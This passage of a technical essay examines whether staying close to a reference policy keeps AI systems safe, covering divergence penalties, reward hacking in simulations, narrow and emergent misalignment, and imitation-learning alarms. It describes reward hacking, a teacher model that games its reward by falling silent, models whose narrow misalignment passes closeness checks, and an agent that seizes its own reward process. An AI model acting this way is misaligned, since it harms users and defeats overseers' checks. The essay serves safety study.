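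Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that plain imitation can also avoid the quadratic growth, without extra labels, if training controls how much the learner's probabilities for whole drives differ from the expert's. The earlier limit was based only on the error rate at single steps.

### Comparing situations as well as actions

A KL penalty in reinforcement learning averages over the states that the new policy visits, but a policy with a small penalty can still cause harm. For example, a machine could start in a good state and have a small chance at each step of slipping into a bad state, which it can never leave. If the chance is 0.001 under the reference and 0.002 under the new policy, the divergence is about 0.0004 nats per step in the good state. If each step counts 0.1% less than the one before it, the machine spends half of its discounted time in the good state under the reference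 and a third under the new policy. If both slip probabilities and the 0.1% discount shrink by the same factor, the divergence per step falls towards zero while these shares barely change.

Laidlaw and colleagues used an example of this kind to prove a general result about penalties based on an f-divergence between action probabilities, a family that includes KL, chi-squared and total variation. For any such penalty, however strong, there is an environment in which some policy gets a higher penalised score than the reference but a lower true reward.

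They propose comparing occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions it visits over time, with later steps counting less. In the example above, the occupancy measures differ clearly because one machine spends much more time in the bad state.

A proxy reward is considered reasonable if it is $r$-correlated, meaning that its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ across the states and actions that the reference visits. The two rewards may still disagree completely in states that the reference rarely or never reaches. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference.

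Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the changes in average reward from the reference to the new policy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. With $\mu$ for the occupancy measures, the theorem is

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2\big(\mu_{\pi} \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}\big)}\right).$$

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one under the reference. Subtracting $r$ times the true reward from the proxy leaves the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. This part has an average of zero and a variance of $1 - r^2$ under the reference, and an average of $\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - r\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$ under the new policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the two averages differ by at most the square root of the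 product of that variance and the chi-squared divergence. Rearranging gives the theorem.

Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference is 0.25. The square root term is then $\sqrt{(1 - 0.8^2) \times 0.25} = 0.3$. If the proxy reward has risen by 0.4 standard deviations, the true reward has risen by at least $(0.4 - 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125$. If the proxy has risen by only 0.2, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.125. The bound guarantees an improvement in true reward only when the proxy gain exceeds the square root term, which grows with the policy's distance from the reference.

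The chi-squared divergence also behaves differently from the KL divergence under heavy tails. The first two changes in the table of extreme errors have KL divergences of 0.0105 and 0.00015 nats, but each has a chi-squared divergence of about 100, so getting the gain from rarer answers doesn't reduce the chi-squared divergence.

The theorem's guarantee depends on the correlation $r$, which nobody can calculate exactly without knowing the true reward. For a learned reward model, though, the model's error gives a lower bound on $r$. If its mean squared error on the reference's behaviour is 10% of the variance of the true reward, $r$ is at least 0.9. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some environments the right-hand side is never positive, even though a better policy exists. And the theorem concerns average reward, so a policy can satisfy it while a rare kind of accident becomes more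 common.

### Traffic, lockdowns and insulin

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in simulations where training on the proxy alone goes badly wrong:

- In the traffic simulation, automated cars join a motorway among human drivers. The true aim is short journeys and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Without a penalty, an automated car learns to stop on the slip road for good. The cars behind it never get anywhere, but traffic on the motorway moves faster because nobody has to let them in.
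- In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of its decisions.
- In the glucose simulation, the policy gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to their health, whereas the proxy puts the price of insulin first.

The references were policies that imitated a standard model of human driving, a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies, and a conventional insulin controller. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each kind of penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

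| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

The glucose results are the clearest. With all 14 coefficients tested for the KL penalty on actions, the median result was worse than the reference. A policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, which barely changes its action probabilities, while the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy detects this drift because it compares the glucose levels the two policies produce. Training with that penalty closed most of the gap between the reference and a policy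 trained on the true reward.

Replacing KL with chi-squared made little difference in these three simulations when the penalty still compared only actions. In the glucose simulation, the chi-squared penalty on actions scored −74.8, while a KL penalty on occupancy scored −48.9, so most of the improvement came from comparing occupancy. But in the traffic simulation, a chi-squared penalty on states alone scored only −2.18, barely better than the reference. The team also chose the best coefficients using the true reward, which would not be available in a real application.

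Closeness is less convenient to measure when comparing occupancy measures, because the states a policy reaches depend on how the world responds. Laidlaw and colleagues ran both policies in the simulator, trained a second network to classify which policy the states and actions came from, and used its output to estimate the divergence. With a real patient, collecting those data would mean letting the untested policy control the insulin.

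For a chatbot that writes one answer to one prompt, the two approaches agree. Only one sequence of words leads to any given text, so a policy that matches the reference's word probabilities also matches its probabilities for whole texts. The language-model column therefore compares KL with chi-squared and has no separate result for occupancy. The two approaches are no longer equivalent when the model uses tools or has a long conversation, because its next input then also depends on a computer system or another person.

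### A bound under one system prompt

An average divergence limits changes only on the inputs it is averaged over. Latif and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. They trained it with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told it to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. They then tested it without the prompt, because people who download an open model may not use one. One training run included a KL penalty, and its logged divergence stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token.

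Divergence measured on the training inputs, which all include the system prompt, doesn't show how the policy behaves in chats without it. A situation is the whole text so far, so the same request with and without the system prompt counts as two different situations. A policy could copy the reference exactly when the system prompt is present and help with every harmful request when it is absent, and its divergence on the training inputs would still be zero.

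A real network uses the same weights in both situations, so changes often carry over from one to the other, but by an unknown amount. For a small change $u$ in the weights, the divergence is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, u^{\top} F u ,$$

where the matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, measures how strongly changes to the weights affect answers to the training inputs. A change that hardly affects those answers costs almost nothing, even if it has a large effect on answers to other inputs.

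This training caused no harm in the experiment. Without the system prompt, the model gave unsafe responses 15.4% of the time before training and 15.2% afterwards. But the logged divergence does little to rule out harm, even in chats with the system prompt, because answers during training averaged between 700 and 800 tokens. At 0.0019 nats per token, the total divergence could reach about 1.4 nats per answer, and Pinsker's inequality would then allow the unsafe rate to change by more than 80 percentage points.

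Latif and colleagues also tried penalizing the distance between the policy's weights and the reference's weights, which doesn't depend on any choice of inputs. In otherwise matching runs with a different training algorithm, the unsafe rate without the system prompt was 9.9% with this penalty and 13.8% without the penalty. They did not estimate how fast the unsafe rate can change as the weights move, so they can't turn a limit on this distance into a limit on the unsafe rate.

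### Harm in a narrow domain

Even an average over the right inputs can hide a large change in a small group of them. Suppose one request in 1,000 asks about the dose of a medicine. The reference gives a dangerous answer to 1% of these requests and the new policy to 99%, but the two policies behave identically on all other requests. The divergence is 4.5 nats on the dose requests and 0.0045 nats averaged over all requests. Dangerous answers rise by only about one per 1,000 requests overall, so bounds on the average still hold, but almost everyone who asks about a dose gets a dangerous answer.

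Researchers studying emergent misalignment have trained models that behave much like this. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on harmful examples from one domain, such as computer code with hidden security flaws, also starts to give harmful answers in unrelated conversations. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner and Soligo tried to keep the harm within one domain by training models on bad medical advice with a KL penalty that preserved the original behaviour in other domains. The models gave bad medical advice but did not give misaligned answers to general questions. They would have passed a closeness check that used only general questions.

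Such models don't seem to arise easily by accident. According to the later paper *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, general misalignment is a more stable and efficient training solution than narrow misalignment. Without the penalty on other domains, the harm would probably have spread and been easier to notice.

The same penalty formula has a different effect when it is averaged over the harmful examples. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, and calculated the KL penalty on those examples. This prevented the broad misalignment and also kept the models from learning the narrow harmful behaviour. The protection may be temporary, since Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding that the misalignment spreads again after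 a small amount of training without the penalty.

Tests of behaviour can miss narrow changes for the same reason. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned and was then trained on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour to correct it. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but still gave many when the system prompt was about coding. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training on well-behaved examples made four models worse, mainly in the domain that matched the examples. One small Llama model gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of privacy questions after training on privacy examples, compared with 13% after training on safety examples. Both papers are evidence that harm can be confined to certain inputs, but neither reports how far the models diverged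 from their references, so they don't show that the harm occurred at a small average distance. To detect such harm by measuring closeness, testers would have to include coding prompts or privacy questions among their inputs, so they would need to know in advance where the behaviour might have changed.

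## What if the reference is unsafe or only a copy of a trusted policy?

The guarantees for a policy close to a safe reference assume that the reference is the policy people trust. Usually it is only a model trained to imitate recordings of that policy. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) finds that a policy close to such a copy may not be close to the trusted policy, and that collecting more recordings helps very little.

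### Close to the copy, far from the original

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two towns each within 5 km of a third are at most 10 km apart. Cohen and colleagues prove this with two biased coins. The trusted coin never lands heads. Its copy lands heads 1% of the time, and the new policy is identical to the copy. The new policy is at distance zero from the copy, and the trusted coin is 0.01 nats from the copy, because $-\log 0.99 \approx 0.01$. But the new policy is infinitely far from the trusted coin, because it sometimes lands heads and the trusted coin never does. If heads becomes rarer in both the copy and the new policy, the trusted coin's distance from the copy shrinks towards zero, but the new policy remains infinitely far from the trusted coin.

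A new policy can stay close to the copy and still be far from the trusted policy because KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Training on demonstrations makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{trusted} \,\|\, \text{copy})$ small. This divergence is an average over the trusted policy's actions, so the copy is penalized heavily for giving low probability to something the trusted policy did, but only slightly for leaving some probability on something the trusted policy never does. A KL penalty then keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{copy})$ small. Neither step limits $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{trusted})$, the divergence that matters for safety.

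A pharmacist has served 98 patients and always used the left bottle. A program that learns to copy the pharmacist from these records, with no prior assumption about which bottle is more likely, would give the right bottle a probability of $1/(98+2) = 1\%$ by Laplace's rule of succession. A likelihood-ratio cap of 10 measured from this copy allows a new policy to use the right bottle for 10% of patients. The same cap measured from the pharmacist would forbid the right bottle altogether. A KL budget of 4.6 nats from the copy would let the new policy use the right bottle every time. With a million records instead of 98, this would take 13.8 nats, so ten thousand times as much data only triples the budget needed.

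### What a perfect imitator can't rule out

The pharmacist's records concerned the same choice between two bottles, but an imitator in a new situation has less to go on. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that considers every computer program that might have produced the data. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, which favours simple explanations. Programs that predict the recorded actions well gain weight relative to the others, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

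One of these programs behaves like a careful human until some event $E$ happens for the first time, then switches to whatever actions earn the most reward. Until $E$ happens, it makes exactly the same predictions as the plain program without the switch, so no recording made before then can be used to tell them apart. If adding the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the altered program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the plain one. Every program in the mixture has an altered version, so together the altered versions have at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight.

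Write $\pi^*$ for the reward-seeking behaviour after the switch and $\pi_{\text{copy}}$ for the imitator. For every sequence of actions $a$ that follows $E$,

$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(a) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\, \pi^*(a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{copy}}) \le \Delta \log 2 .$$

This limit covers everything the policy does from then on, however many steps it takes. Most of the divergence comes at the start. Once the reward-seeking actions begin, the altered programs predict them better than the plain ones do and gain weight, so the imitator assigns higher probability to further reward-seeking actions.

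If the extra instructions took 500 bits, the switch would use at most 347 nats. That is far more than any sensible limit for a single answer, but an assistant allowed an average of 0.01 nats per word could use that much over about 35,000 words.

### The theorem and its limits

Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies this argument to any reward function and any event that has never happened before. Once the event occurs, there is a policy that earns an average reward as close to the maximum as you like, and its total divergence from the imitator is limited by

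$$\Delta = d + K(\text{reward}) + K(\text{event}) + K(\text{target}).$$

Here $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and $d$ is a small constant for the code that searches for good actions. The last term encodes how much reward to aim for, and it can grow as the target approaches the maximum. The other terms are small if the reward and the event are simple to describe; for example, a program that adds up the rewards received is very short.

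The bound doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrators were or, directly, on how much data the imitator has seen. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so events that happen for the first time are more complicated to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event of your last month with the simplest one of your second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It eventually grows more slowly even than the logarithm of the logarithm, which is only about 3 for a billion. This is because the arrival of a particular moment counts as an event, and some enormous numbers, such as a one followed by a hundred zeros, have very short descriptions. A policy can copy the imitator exactly until such a moment and save all its allowed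 deviation for afterwards.

High reward is dangerous only if the reward differs from what people want. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent in the real world that could permanently secure the highest reward by taking control of the process that rewards it. If only such strategies earn nearly the maximum reward, and the agent is capable enough to find them, a loose KL budget won't prevent them, even if no demonstrator would ever use them.

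These are strong assumptions. The theorem establishes that a policy exists, but ordinary training may never find it. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the policy's KL divergence from the reference, so a tight enough limit on total divergence over the agent's whole life might still rule the policy out. And no computer can run Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues reply that it models extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there is a warning about imitators that become more careful and open-minded. That warning seems reasonable, but engineers can't use it to work out how many nats of divergence a dangerous plan would add when the reference is a real network. The coin example needs none of these assumptions, although it shows only that the gap can exist, not that training will exploit it.

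### A teacher who stops talking

To look for the effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student. The open model Mixtral-8x7B served as the reference and wrote the student's lines. A separate model rated how positive each student reply sounded, which gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

A fixed penalty per nat didn't work well. Either the teacher found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so high that the teacher learned nothing. The team therefore built a network that can't exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation, and gradually raised the budget during training to 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because its teacher had learned much less than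 the others.

The trained teachers drifted into saying nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many more turns fit in 256 tokens when they are empty. With 20 nats, the teacher used some on the first few silences and then needed almost none to continue, because a model gives another empty turn high probability after several in a row. It also switched from double to single spacing, which fit in still more turns. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't force the silence completely, but it used almost all 10 trying.

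GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and chose the better one and the more complex or unpredictable one.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against the 10-nat teacher | Original, 84.7% | Original, 71.0% |
| Original model against the 20-nat teacher | Original, 88.7% | Original, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against the 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

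The team also doubled the length of the conversations while keeping the total budget the same, which halves the average divergence per token. The teacher with 10 nats was silent about as often as before, and the one with 20 nats was silent more often. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the divergence per token is low, so Cohen and colleagues advise people who train language models to look at the total divergence.

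Some of this may be ordinary overoptimisation, which can happen even when the reference is exactly the policy people trust. Cohen and colleagues think the copy is to blame, because they doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000, the limit for a budget of 10 nats, would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you." This is plausible, but it is a guess about the training data rather than a measurement. They also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test one step of the theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The experiment also produced a teacher that was rude rather than dangerous.

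### Would another distance help?

Cohen and colleagues also found that limiting total variation is worse than limiting KL divergence, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. Under a limit on total variation, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely.

The proof is by contradiction. If the best policy within the limit had raised the probability of an action that doesn't maximise reward, moving a tiny part of that increase to an action that does would raise the reward without increasing the distance, so the policy wouldn't have been the best one.

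In the earlier chatbot example, the best policy within a total variation limit of 0.1 moves ten percentage points from the brief answer to the wrong one, which rises from 1% to 11%. The KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ made the thorough, correct answer more common as well.

A KL limit also rules out anything the reference never does, but an open-minded copy rarely gives a dangerous action zero probability.

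### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose regularising to a more pessimistic imitator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had already designed one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it, rather than averaging over all models. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

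Here is how it would treat the pharmacy if three models of the pharmacist were still plausible:

| | Left bottle | Right bottle | Ask the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 1% | – |
| Model B | 95% | 5% | – |
| Model C | 100% | 0% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 95% | 0% | 5% |

Model C alone is enough to rule out the right bottle. If model C is the true pharmacist, this is exactly what we want.

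The imitator ranks the models by weight and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. If the true demonstrator is one of the models and $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true demonstrator's starting weight, the true demonstrator stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

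The rest of the proof takes one line. Write $\mu$ for the true demonstrator and $\nu$ for the pessimistic imitator. As long as $\mu$ is in the set, $\nu$ never gives an action a higher probability than $\mu$ does, because it takes the minimum. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)} \;\le\; \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\nu(a)} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \nu).$$

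Any policy within a budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrator. The same reasoning applies to a likelihood-ratio cap. Using the pessimistic imitator as the reference thus restores the guarantees that are lost with an ordinary copy, at least for harms the demonstrator avoids.

The drawback is that the system sometimes has to stop and wait for a person. If the plausible models disagree completely, the imitator gives every action zero probability and can only ask the person. The questions become rarer, because the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time steps. But this would still allow a probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$, or about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

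Choosing $\alpha$ is also difficult. If the shortest program for the demonstrator had 1,000 bits, a 1% chance of failure would require an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-303}$, and nobody knows how long a human's program would be. A tiny $\alpha$ keeps many far-fetched models in the set, so the models will disagree more often. Nobody can compute the exact imitator either. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained networks might approximate the plausible set. They hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the networks might overlook the same possibility. They have no experimental results for the remedy.

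### When moving away makes a model safer

Even a perfect copy of the demonstrators can rule out only what they never do. A language model is first trained to imitate text written by millions of people, many of whom would explain things that a chatbot's owner doesn't want it to explain.

Latif and colleagues measured the consequences in OLMo 3, a family of open language models with published versions from each stage of training. They tested versions with 7 billion parameters on two collections of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether each answer gave real assistance. The base model has not yet been trained to follow instructions. One branch of further training produces an ordinary assistant, and another produces a model that reasons at length before it answers. A third group of models is trained by reinforcement learning directly from the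 base model.

| Version of OLMo 3 | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Assistant, after training on example answers | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Assistant, final version | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Reasoning model, after training on example answers | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Reasoning model, final version | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics only | 35.1% | 39.2% |

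With the base model as the reference, a closeness rule would favour an exact copy of it over the final assistant. The data-processing inequality gives a lower limit on how far the assistant must have moved. To reduce unsafe answers from 39.0% to 3.9%, a policy has to be at least

$$0.039 \log \frac{0.039}{0.390} + 0.961 \log \frac{0.961}{0.610} \approx 0.35 \text{ nats}$$

from the base model per answer, averaged over the SORRY-Bench requests. Any limit below this would forbid a model as safe as the final assistant. Most KL penalties used in practice are loose enough to permit such a change, so they wouldn't prevent it. The trouble arises when people treat the distance itself as a measure of danger.

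Moving away from the base model doesn't always help, either. One model trained by reinforcement learning on general tasks gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests. In both main branches, unsafe answers became more common again when the developers followed training on example answers with training to prefer better answers over worse ones. Latif and colleagues didn't measure the distances between these versions, which differ in both data and training objectives. Their results show that a model can become much safer after leaving an unsafe reference, but not how its safety depends on distance.

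Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, varied the distance more directly. They wanted models to stay safe when somebody later trains them for another purpose, such as solving school mathematics problems, which often weakens a model's refusals. Their method trains a model to keep its reward high across all policies within a given KL divergence of it, rather than only at its current settings. For a small divergence $\rho$, the lowest average reward among those policies is about

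$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(r)} .$$

If the reward has a standard deviation of 0.07 and $\rho$ is 0.02 nats, later training can reduce the average reward by at most about 0.014. This limit is smaller for a consistently safe model than for one with the same average and more variation, so the method favours consistency.

This kind of training also includes a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its version from before safety training. The team tried different penalty strengths. Among settings that preserved the model's helpfulness and the variety of its answers, weaker penalties and larger divergences from that version produced models that stayed safer after later training. They attribute this to strong penalties leaving too little room to find a consistently safe policy. The finding holds only within that range and for this method, so it doesn't imply that a model should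 move as far as possible.

The same study found the opposite result when the reference was a model that had learned to refuse, rather than one that hadn't. Sabbaghi and colleagues took several safety-trained models, trained them further on mathematics, and measured how far they moved from their safety-trained versions. The further they moved, the lower their safety scores fell, although larger models lost less.

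### Drivers who roll through stop signs

Human demonstrators have unsafe habits too. Many drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping, and some driver-assistance software has done the same. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta included a "rolling stop" function that let a car pass through an all-way-stop intersection at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Tesla introduced the function in October 2020. In early 2022, after two meetings with the regulator, the company recalled 53,822 vehicles to disable it. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries caused by the function.

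Tesla's engineers designed this rolling-stop function, so it isn't evidence that a network learned the habit from drivers. But its conditions show why copying the habit would be risky. The driver had to enable it, the car had to detect no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists, visibility had to be good, and every road entering the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. A person who rolls through a stop sign has usually checked some of these things by looking left and right, and a system that copied the roll without the checks would be more dangerous.

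This can happen even when the copy is statistically perfect. Suppose a driver looks down the side road, rolls through if it is clear, and stops if a car is coming. The side road is clear 95% of the time. The learned policy receives only images from a front-facing camera, which don't show the side road. Nothing in those images predicts whether the driver will roll or stop, so the best copy rolls 95% of the time whether or not a car is coming. In 4.75% of all approaches, it pulls out in front of another car, which the driver never does. The KL divergence is still zero, because for any given camera image the copy's action probabilities match the driver's exactly. If those probabilities were also conditioned on what the driver could see, the divergence would be infinite.

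A demonstrator's skill or equipment can have the same effect. In the braking example, a learned policy that sends the same command as the demonstrator at the same moment would still hit the obstacle if its car's brakes responded 0.1 seconds later.

Problems at intersections continued after the 2022 recall. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the Beta software because it might cause crashes, for example by driving straight on from a turn-only lane or failing to stop completely (Fortune, 2023). The software also didn't always keep to speed limits. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million vehicles. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 reports of traffic violations with the system switched on, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. Most of the reports concerned cars that drove through red lights or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic.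 NHTSA is also still evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (*ODI Resume*, 2026).

None of these documents says that the software learned the violations from people. Imitation would be an odd explanation for some violations, such as entering a lane of oncoming traffic, because few drivers do that deliberately. It is a more plausible explanation for speeding, since so many people speed.

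Tesla has defended speeding on the grounds that its cars stay close to the speed of other traffic. In *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for an exemption from European rules, Tesla asks to let its driving system exceed the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic does. It examined 708 European cases in which the system had exceeded the limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median of the traffic around it, and in 99.9% it drove no faster than the fastest vehicle. Matching the traffic is reasonable to a point, because a car that is much slower than everyone else can also be a hazard. But these figures measure similarity to other drivers, and they would be just as high if everybody drove dangerously fast.

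### Choosing better demonstrators

Engineers can choose careful drivers for a self-driving car to copy, discard recordings of mistakes, or remove harmful answers from a language model's training data. Tesla, for example, says its network learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans", a narrower reference than human driving in general.

This can work well, but somebody has to decide which recordings are good enough. A curator who removes only the drives that end in a crash will keep nearly all the rolling stops, because most of them end harmlessly. In the example with the side road, this curator would keep every one, since the driver rolls only when the road is clear. A curator who applies traffic law would remove them all. A policy can imitate either set of recordings closely, and how closely it does so doesn't show which set is safer.

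If a language model gives unsafe answers to a request 39% of the time, filtering out those answers and scaling up the probabilities of the rest produces a new reference that is $-\log 0.61 \approx 0.49$ nats from the old one. A policy that matches the new reference is therefore at distance zero from it but 0.49 nats from the old one. The safety improvement comes from the filter, and any mistakes the filter makes carry over into the new reference. If it misses one in ten unsafe answers and discards no safe ones, about 6% of the remaining answers are unsafe.

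Filtering also doesn't solve the problem that Cohen and colleagues identified. Even if no recording contains a certain behaviour, an ordinary copy may assign it some probability in situations that the recordings don't cover.

Still, judging recordings can be much easier than writing down a complete safety constraint. A driving instructor who watches a recording of a drive can see that it was reckless without an equation for the car's motion or a list of every possible hazard. Methods that learn a constraint from safe data also need someone to judge which data is safe. If a reference policy is built only from drives the instructor judged safe, staying close to it can apply the instructor's standard in situations that resemble those drives.

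We can check whether this has worked by measuring outcomes. Tesla's application also reports 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile with the system than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. The comparison doesn't control for weather, traffic density or time of day, and a human driver supervised the system throughout, so it can't establish how safe the software is on its own. But if the cars had copied a dangerous habit from the drivers who taught them, the collision rate would rise, while a measure of similarity to those drivers wouldn't reveal the danger.

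## Does deviation from demonstrations predict failure?

A distance that can't define safety may still warn of failure. Researchers test this by measuring some distance while a robot or car operates and checking whether it rises before something goes wrong. Most count task failures, which aren't the same as harm. A robot can fail to pick up a tin of soup without hurting anybody, or scald someone while successfully serving soup.

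### An alarm for a simulated car

Zhang and Cho's driving system, SafeDAgger, uses an alarm of this kind, based on the squared difference in steering angle between the learned driver and the reference driver. The alarm threshold is 0.0025, which is a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, or 2.5% of the full range. Zhang and Cho chose this threshold so that about a fifth of the initial training images would count as unsafe, rather than deriving it from crashes.

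Consulting the reference driver at every moment would defeat the purpose of learning to drive, so a small second network uses the driving network's internal signals to predict whether the deviation exceeds the threshold. When it predicts that the deviation is too large, the reference driver takes over.

Zhang and Cho tested the system for up to three laps on each of three tracks not used in training. A network trained only to imitate the reference drove poorly alone but perfectly when the alarm could hand control to the reference, which drove 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three more rounds of training on flagged images, the network also drove perfectly without help.

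The test favoured the alarm in some ways. The reference knew the positions of the other cars, which the learned driver had to work out from an image, so a handover usually put a better driver in charge. The alarm also seemed to flag images with other cars or the start of a sharp bend, where mistakes are likely to be serious. Zhang and Cho didn't compare the alarm with handing over at random for the same share of the time, so we can't tell how much its timing helped.

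The distance doesn't include braking, so a car that steers straight into an obstacle, like the late-braking one described earlier, would have zero deviation until impact.

### Free space and tight spots

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) object in *ThriftyDAgger* that the same deviation can be harmless in one place and serious in another. A gripper can stray far from what a person would do while moving through empty air, but a small error matters when it is closing on an object. Checking only for unfamiliar situations also misses some risks, since moving a spoon towards someone's mouth requires precision even if the robot has seen many demonstrations of it. Their method therefore estimates novelty and risk separately, and the robot asks a person for help if either is too high.

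To estimate novelty, they train several policies on different random samples of the demonstrations and compare their outputs. If an action has $m$ components, such as movements in three directions, then

$$\text{Novelty}(s) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Var}_j\big[\pi_j(s)_i\big],$$

where the variance is taken over the policies $\pi_j$. The policies tend to agree in situations that the demonstrations cover and to disagree elsewhere.

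The risk estimate concerns the robot's chance of finishing the task. A network learns $Q(s,a)$, the discounted probability of reaching the goal after action $a$ in state $s$, and the risk is

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q(s,a) .$$

The training target for $Q$ is 1 at the goal, and elsewhere it is the next step's $Q$ multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 50 steps has a $Q$ of $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$ and a risk of 0.39. The risk estimate is therefore better for ranking states than as a literal probability, and the method uses it to rank them. With a budget of 1%, the thresholds select the riskiest 1% and the most novel 1% of the states the robot has visited. The formula doesn't account for injury or damage, so a robot that reliably delivers the food but jabs people with the spoon would have a low estimated risk.

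In the main test, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Each method started from 30 demonstrations and practised for 10,000 steps, with a person taking over at times. The table shows the number of human actions per successful training run. It also includes a method in which the person watched constantly and decided when to step in.

| What triggers help | Success without help | Human actions in training | Success with help |
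|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted deviation (SafeDAgger) | 24 of 100 | 19.8 | 17 of 20 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 7.8 | 18 of 20 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 35.1 | 12 of 20 |
| Novelty or risk (ThriftyDAgger) | 73 of 100 | 43.6 | 20 of 20 |
| The person's own judgement | 57 of 100 | 20.3 | 20 of 20 |

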